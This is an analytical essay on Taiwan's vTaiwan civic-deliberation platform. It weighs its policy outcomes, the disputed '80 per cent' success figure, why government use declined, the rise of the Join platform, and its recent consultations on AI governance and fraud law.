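In August 2016 vTaiwan opened a discussion on whether to give financial technology firms a regulatory sandbox. It used Sli.do, which lets an audience submit questions and vote them up or down. That month it also used Sli.do for a revision of the Company Act that dealt with companies' foreign names. Sli.do produces a ranked list but does not group voters by opinion, so the list cannot show whether people who otherwise disagree support the same point.

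The cabinet approved a financial sandbox bill in May 2017 and parliament passed it on 29 December, according to an official summary quoted in Wu's (2025) doctoral dissertation at National Taiwan University, *Regulatory Policy from Passive Defense to Active Assistance*. The president promulgated the act on 31 January 2018, and it took effect on 30 April. Taiwan's government described it as the world's first separate statute for a financial sandbox, since Britain and Singapore had relied on guidelines.

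vTaiwan's share in this is uncertain. In a draft information page, g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* (2018), the volunteers wrote that vTaiwan "helped pass" the act, and Horton went further and wrote that vTaiwan had led to it. Wu instead credits a worldwide fashion that began with Britain's sandbox in 2016, together with strong pressure from Taiwanese legislators. The British scheme was already running when the vTaiwan discussion began, so the basic idea did not originate there. Participants might still have influenced the details. To show that, one would need a list of points they agreed on to compare with the act, and the consultation skipped the reflection stage, which would normally have produced one. Despite the pressure to legislate at once, the cabinet took another nine months to approve a bill.

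The act itself has disappointed. By May 2025, seven years after it took effect, the regulator had approved ten experiments, four of which had become operating businesses. Wu compares this with 175 approvals in Britain, 361 in Hong Kong and 324 in South Korea, whose scheme started a year after Taiwan's. The schemes differ in what they accept, so the totals are only roughly comparable. But market size can hardly explain the gap, because Hong Kong has about a third of Taiwan's population.

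Wu blames the design. The regulator admits only projects that would break an existing rule, which shuts out firms whose services are legal or whose legal position is unclear. Applying, taking part and leaving all cost too much, and the paperwork is heavy. A firm also bears the whole risk that the law will still not let it operate after it completes its experiment. Wu recommends replacing the act with a new statute, because amending a few clauses would not be enough. A meeting between start-ups and the regulator might have exposed practical problems like these before the bill was written.

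### The outcomes compared

| Consultation | Outcome | Legal position | Link to participants' views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely held companies | Statute | In force since September 2015 | Several points from the March meeting appear in the law |
| Fintech sandbox | Statute | In force since April 2018 | Not documented |
| Equity crowdfunding | Ministry rule | Approved in April 2015, according to g0v | The fundraising threshold, according to g0v |
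| Uber | Ministry rule | Multi-purpose taxi rules since October 2016 | Some agreed points adopted |
| Online alcohol sales | Draft abandoned | Online sales still banned | The draft matched the agreed limits |
| Airbnb | No traceable change | No new rule identified | None documented |

The alcohol draft never became law, but it matched its participants' conclusions more closely than either statute can be shown to. A consultation can therefore influence a ministry's draft that never becomes law, or have little effect on one that does.

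### What "80 per cent" counts

The most quoted measure of vTaiwan's results is that 80 per cent of 26 cases led to "decisive government action". Horton took the figure from vTaiwan's website in August 2018, but the volunteers' draft page from March of that year dates it to the end of February, so it was already six months old. An earlier tally in g0v's inventory gives 16 of 19 topics (84 per cent) by January 2017. The two counts imply that vTaiwan added seven cases in about thirteen months and that roughly five of them succeeded.

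Both figures come from people who ran the process. The line about 16 of 19 topics appears under Audrey Tang's name in the shared document, and Tang had been Digital Minister since October 2016. Shu Yang Lin, another contributor, drafted the page with the 80 per cent figure. Neither document defines decisive action or lists the cases that qualified, so outsiders cannot repeat the count.

The milestones in the inventory suggest a broad definition. Besides the Company Act and the crowdfunding rule, they include principles for classifying and licensing government data. The National Development Council, the government's planning agency, approved these in November 2015, along with an open-data licence written jointly with civil society. That was a real decision, though it needed no statute. But the timeline also includes a group of telecommunications bills passing the cabinet's review. If cabinet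 approval is enough, the alcohol bill would count as a success even though selling alcohol online is still illegal.

The 2018 draft page gives further reason for caution. It lists a consultation on intimate images shared without consent under "A Few Accomplishments", but describes only a Pol.is survey held in June and July 2017 and mentions no government response. It also lists more than 4,000 participants for the Uber survey, over twice as many as the voting data show.

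Even the number of cases was debatable. The inventory lists "vanished topics" that had dropped off the website or had never been on it. One of these, a judicial-reform group's proposal to change the law on lawyers, was discussed on another site, and the volunteers asked themselves whether work done elsewhere counted as theirs. Because the totals were so small, two more unsuccessful topics would have lowered the January 2017 rate from 84 to 76 per cent.

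The larger problem is that the count covers only topics that ministries had proposed or accepted. Officials had little reason to volunteer a subject they did not plan to act on. The finance ministry had wanted online alcohol sales for years before it came to vTaiwan, and the economics ministry had a company-law draft ready within six weeks of the site's launch. Many of these plans would probably have led to some official action without a consultation.

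Counting refused proposals as failures would lower the success rate too. If ministries had turned away ten proposals from the public on top of the 26 cases, to use an invented number, the rate would be 21 out of 36, or 58 per cent. Estimating vTaiwan's own effect would also require comparing its cases with similar bills from the same ministries that did not go through it, and the published figures do not include such a comparison.

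## Why government use fell away and what vTaiwan does now

Most of vTaiwan's consultations date from its first three years. No record gives yearly figures, but the running totals show roughly when new cases stopped arriving.

| Date of count | Cases |
|---|---|
| June 2015 | about 10 |
| January 2017 | 19 |
| End of February 2018 | 26 |
| August 2018 | 26 |
| January 2020 | 26 |
| December 2023 | more than 28 |

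The January 2020 figure comes from a transcript on archive.tw of a conversation between Tang and Beth Noveck's team at the GovLab. Tang said that a few bills had since become law but the number of cases had not changed. One consultation was under way, on whether to classify e-scooters as electric bicycles or scooters. The people affected had reached an agreement, but it had not led to a regulation.

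Jason Hsu, a former opposition legislator who helped create vTaiwan, later said that the platform "hasn't been used for any major decisions since 2018", and the totals support his claim. In *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, Noveck quotes this remark from the Daily Beast, an American news site.

In July 2016 the premier reportedly instructed that all substantial national issues should go through a process like vTaiwan's. Tang says only that legislators asked the premier for such a commitment, and does not say how the premier answered. If the premier did give this instruction, it had little effect. Two years later, Horton reported that the administration was using vTaiwan only for digital economy issues.

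### Why the cases stopped

Hsu blamed the decline on the government having no duty to adopt vTaiwan's results. He called vTaiwan "a tiger without teeth" in 2018, and later said legislators did not take it seriously for this reason. But the government had no such duty in 2015 either, when ministries were taking on a new topic every few weeks. The lack of a duty left ministries free to stop, but it does not explain why they stopped in 2018.

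The loss of a ministerial sponsor doesn't fit the dates either. vTaiwan had no minister behind it from May 2016, when Jaclyn Tsai's government left office, until Tang became digital minister that October. Tang credits opposition pressure and questions in parliament with keeping it alive during those five months. New cases kept arriving until early 2018, and the drop came after that, while Tang, who had helped build vTaiwan, was in the cabinet.

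But the kind of sponsorship had changed. Tsai had invited every ministry to propose at least one case. Tang described a more limited role of making sure the right officials turned up if the volunteers wanted them. Tang attended about one weekly meeting in ten. Karen Yu, a legislator from the ruling party, told Horton that vTaiwan was "not a huge priority" for the administration and had come "close to death" at times. The end of active recruitment of cases probably did more harm than the five months without a minister.

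Some of vTaiwan's supporters thought its range of topics was too narrow. Chia-Liang Kao of g0v argued that the government could have built up vTaiwan's credibility by using it for pension and labour reform, which were contentious and mattered to many more people. Wu Min Hsuan, an activist from the Sunflower Movement, also regarded pension reform as a missed chance. It is hard to know whether vTaiwan would have coped with these issues. Tang told Noveck's team that the process works best when ministers and legislators know very little about an emerging topic, and they already knew a good deal about pensions.

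The narrow range kept vTaiwan small, but it does not explain the drop, because new digital questions kept coming up. Self-driving vehicles, 5G and platform businesses all needed rules. The government set up regulatory sandboxes for them, and Tang counts these sandboxes among vTaiwan's offshoots.

The burden on volunteers is harder to assess. A draft of *Plurality*, a 2024 book by the economist Glen Weyl, Tang and other contributors, attributed vTaiwan's "relative decline" to the effort it required, its narrow scope and the lack of any mandate for government to respond. Volunteers found the passage that March and discussed whether to suggest changes (g0v, 2024). *Civic Technology and Its Role in Digital Democracy*, a study for Taiwan's digital ministry, found that g0v as a whole struggles to keep long-term contributors because most of them are unpaid, and that its projects suffer when prominent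 members leave (Liu and Chiang, 2024).

But in January 2020, almost two years into the lull, Tang said more people were coming to vTaiwan's meetings every week. They were checking presidential candidates' claims in real time and bringing supporters of rival parties together to talk. People who had time for this could presumably have run another consultation if a ministry had asked. The later shortage of volunteers may be partly a result of the drop in government use.

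### The move to Join

The explanation that best fits the timing of the decline in government use is that staff and attention shifted to Join, the government's own participation platform, which opened in 2015, a few months after vTaiwan. Anyone legally registered in Taiwan can start a petition on Join about almost any subject. If it gathers 5,000 signatures, the responsible agencies must give a reasoned reply.

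As minister, Tang reshaped Join and built a network of participation officers, the civil servants in each ministry who handle public participation. Every month the officers voted to choose two cases for a process much like vTaiwan's, with career civil servants as the main facilitators. They had handled 60 cases by January 2020. At two a month, they must have started around mid-2017, less than a year before vTaiwan's total stopped rising.

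Join also reached many more people. By August 2018 it had nearly five million users in a country of 23 million, and they were older and less technically minded than vTaiwan's users. Horton describes a vote on a proposal to introduce caning as a punishment for drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse. More than 10,000 people took part through Pol.is and at first split into three camps, one of which thought caning too lenient. They eventually agreed on statements about prevention, and the proposals under consideration included alcohol locks for cars.

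Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Join platform & vTaiwan* counted 13,853 proposals by June 2022, of which only 289, or about 2 per cent, had reached the threshold for an official reply. One early success was a proposal by a group of businesswomen to relax Taiwan's restrictions on menstrual cups. They collected 6,100 signatures within two weeks, and the authorities approved the proposal in March 2017.

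vTaiwan's volunteers do not agree that Join grew out of their work. In the 2024 chat, one suggested describing Join as what vTaiwan had evolved into. Two others remembered the platforms starting at about the same time, and one of them compared Join to older petition sites such as We the People in the United States. Tang maintains that both the petitions and the officers' meetings were adaptations of vTaiwan. That is convincing for the meetings, but less so for the petitions, which had obvious models abroad.

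### The bill that would have required support

The Digital Communications Act was the main attempt to give vTaiwan's approach a basis in law. Tang summarized the bill as requiring digital-economy issues to go through "an open, multistakeholder process that the government has the duty to support". When Horton wrote about it in August 2018, a few months before the expected vote, it was still unclear what "support" would mean. Tang said in another transcript on archive.tw that the bill would secure constant state support for "vTaiwan-like processes" without tying the state to vTaiwan itself.

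The bill would have addressed only part of Hsu's objection, because its clause on replies to such forums would not have required the cabinet to adopt the forums' conclusions.

The bill failed in 2019 for what Tang called "a very technical reason". President Tsai Ing-wen, who was seeking a second term, and her main opponent had both promised a digital ministry or council. This made the bill's wording out of date, because it gave the duty to the cabinet as a whole. Tang expected the law creating the new body to deal with the matter instead. Tang's explanation may well be accurate, but legislators could presumably have amended the clause if they had cared enough.

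Taiwan created a digital ministry with Tang as its first minister, but vTaiwan did not gain a legal basis. In autumn 2024, the volunteers voted on a topic for the first of a new series of public meetings. According to a report by vTaiwan, they chose the question of whether central government should make online deliberation like vTaiwan's a formal part of policymaking.

### Whether the methods survived inside government

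An interviewer put Hsu's criticism to Tang in an exchange published by PDIS, the office that Tang set up in 2016. Tang replied, according to a transcript on archive.tw, that vTaiwan was moving into "a much more lab-like, research-like role", while Join, the participation officers and state-run deliberative polling had become well institutionalised. Tang had made this argument more fully to Noveck's team in 2020, saying that the volunteers try out a method, the government adopts it if it works, and the volunteers then look for something new. If so, a fall in the number of vTaiwan's own cases could be a sign of success.

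Good evidence supports part of this. The participation officers handled more than twice as many cases as vTaiwan in about half the time. Liu and Chiang agree that the cabinet's platform adopted the essence of vTaiwan. In an interview transcript from the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang also described plans to use Pol.is for "alignment assemblies", which are public consultations on AI.

Noveck, who had promoted vTaiwan abroad, wrote that its early success had not turned into lasting impact or made public participation a regular part of policymaking. She compared it with Decide Madrid, a city website that drew almost half a million sign-ups. Residents submitted 28,000 proposals from 2015 onwards, and only one became policy. But Noveck overstates vTaiwan's early success, because she treats all 26 cases as national legislation. Tang put the number at "half a dozen laws", plus some regulations.

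Chen's thesis at National Taiwan University, *Taiwan's E-Participation in Public Policy*, helps to test both views. It compares vTaiwan and Join through documents and interviews, using a framework adapted from the United Nations. vTaiwan's participants were comfortable using the internet and trusted the minister without portfolio to take responsibility for the process. They were more willing to take part and reached consensus easily. Join did more to establish online participation inside the ministries, but it had less influence on policy because it lacked a step for bringing participants' opinions into decisions. Both platforms lacked a proper legal basis, had a fairly narrow group of users and depended on the mediator's personality.

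Chen's findings support Tang on institutionalisation and Noveck on impact. However, they probably describe an early version of Join, since the minister appears to be Jaclyn Tsai. The participation officers' meetings have since supplied part of the missing step. Bertelsmann Stiftung still found little in-depth discussion in Join's petition process in 2022, although it judged the official replies mostly thorough and genuine.

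Tang is right that the government kept many of the methods, and Join gives petitioners a guarantee that vTaiwan's participants never had: the government must answer a petition with 5,000 signatures. But people outside government no longer run the discussion. At vTaiwan they controlled the questions, the records and the timetable, whereas civil servants now choose the cases for the officers' meetings and do most of the facilitating.

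### The consultations on AI

vTaiwan's next substantial funding came from an American company. In May 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI, which gave ten teams US$100,000 each, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *How public participation can improve AI governance*. One grant went to a pilot called Recursive Public. Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute ran it together (Chatham House is a British foreign-policy institute) and wanted to give people who use AI, or feel its effects, a way to express their views on how companies develop it.

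The questions in the online consultations were broad. mySociety's *Learnings from Recursive Public* (2024) lists one about what should be "top of the agenda" as humanity develops AI, and another about whether AI should follow specific principles on human rights, local laws and cultural differences. Questions this general could not lead directly to a rule the way the Uber question did. The sponsor was also a foreign company, so Tsai's old promise that a ministry would reply within seven days did not apply.

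The project left the volunteer community with money of its own for the first time, about NT$640,000 (roughly US$20,000) as of March 2024. The volunteers had no procedure for spending it, so they arranged a meeting to write one.

On 20 December 2024, the volunteers held a workshop in Taipei to collect opinions for Taiwan's planned basic law on AI. They ran it with the Taiwan Network Information Center (TWNIC), which manages the country's internet domain names. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* describes the workshop's method and measures how far opinions moved.

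Before the workshop, 104 people voted in a Pol.is survey, and the software divided them into five opinion groups. The organisers used ChatGPT to summarise what separated the groups, and picked the five most divisive statements for discussion. The 44 workshop participants were self-selected. They rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), heard from people with different views, and rated it again.

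The largest reported shift was on whether governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes. The average rating rose from −0.17 (slightly against) to 0.69 (in favour). On whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, 53.1 per cent of voters changed their rating. The average fell from −0.03 to −0.34, and the spread of opinion (the standard deviation) shrank by a quarter. Ratings changed least on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, where 30 per cent of voters changed their rating and the spread narrowed by 5 per cent.

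These figures show that people changed their answers during the event, but not that discussion caused the change. No comparison group voted twice without talking. Participants could see live results, which the study warns may have drawn them towards the prevailing view. The numbers are also very small. A share of 53.1 per cent fits 17 people out of 32, which suggests that about a quarter of those attending did not rate that statement both times. Yang and Bachmann had also helped design the method they were assessing.

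Participants liked the format. On the same five-point scale, they gave an average of 1.60 to the statement that the discussion had helped them learn new perspectives.

The workshop may have had some influence on policy. The volunteers presented its findings to Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission in March 2025. Peter Jia Wei Cui, vTaiwan's coordinator, says in People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* that some of the findings appeared in the commission's recommendations on the draft AI law. This is his own assessment, and the ministry and then parliament would have to accept a recommendation before it became a rule.

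### The fraud act

Parliament passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act on 12 July 2024 (Chung, 2024, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*). vTaiwan held its event on the act in December, according to People Powered. The volunteers thought human rights had received too little attention in the debate because of heavy losses to online fraud, and they wanted people to discuss how much power the state should have to prevent such crimes. In vTaiwan's original process, this discussion would have come before the bill.

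No ministry had committed to replying, so the volunteers took their proposal to Join, where it passed the signature threshold. A follow-up meeting was due in October 2025. Cui also reported interest from some members of the ruling party. *Legislators approve amendments to Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act* (Chung, 2025) reports that a parliamentary committee gave preliminary approval in December 2025 to amendments that would raise penalties and speed up proceedings. There is no evidence that the amendments came from vTaiwan's proposal.

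The volunteers have also been testing AI as a discussion aid, with mixed results. At one event they used it to remove offensive or emotional wording from participants' comments. The Mandarin word for "driver" is also slang for someone who collects cash for a fraud gang. The AI replaced it with a phrase meaning "basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused local participants.

### vTaiwan in 2025 and 2026

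By 2025 vTaiwan was running entirely on volunteers, without direct government support. People Powered reports five to seven active contributors and an average of about 50 participants per event, most of them well educated and aged between 20 and 40. For each of five meetings planned between October 2024 and June 2025, vTaiwan budgeted NT$3,000 for the venue, NT$3,000 for a speaker and NT$1,000 for snacks. Cui said the group had no figures on how many policies it had shaped. It looks instead for signs of influence, such as an invitation from an agency or a successful petition on Join.

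The work continued into 2026 on a similar scale. vTaiwan's *20260318 小松* (2026), the notes from an online meeting on 18 March, lists three participants. They were rebuilding the website, planning work with TWNIC on AI governance and trying out a new tool for online meetings. They had applied to a Mozilla programme on AI and democracy, and had talked with an Australian cryptographer about possibly working together on age verification. The report on the fraud event was still an outline. The notes mention no consultation for a ministry, and there is no evidence that any vTaiwan consultation since 2023 has changed a rule.
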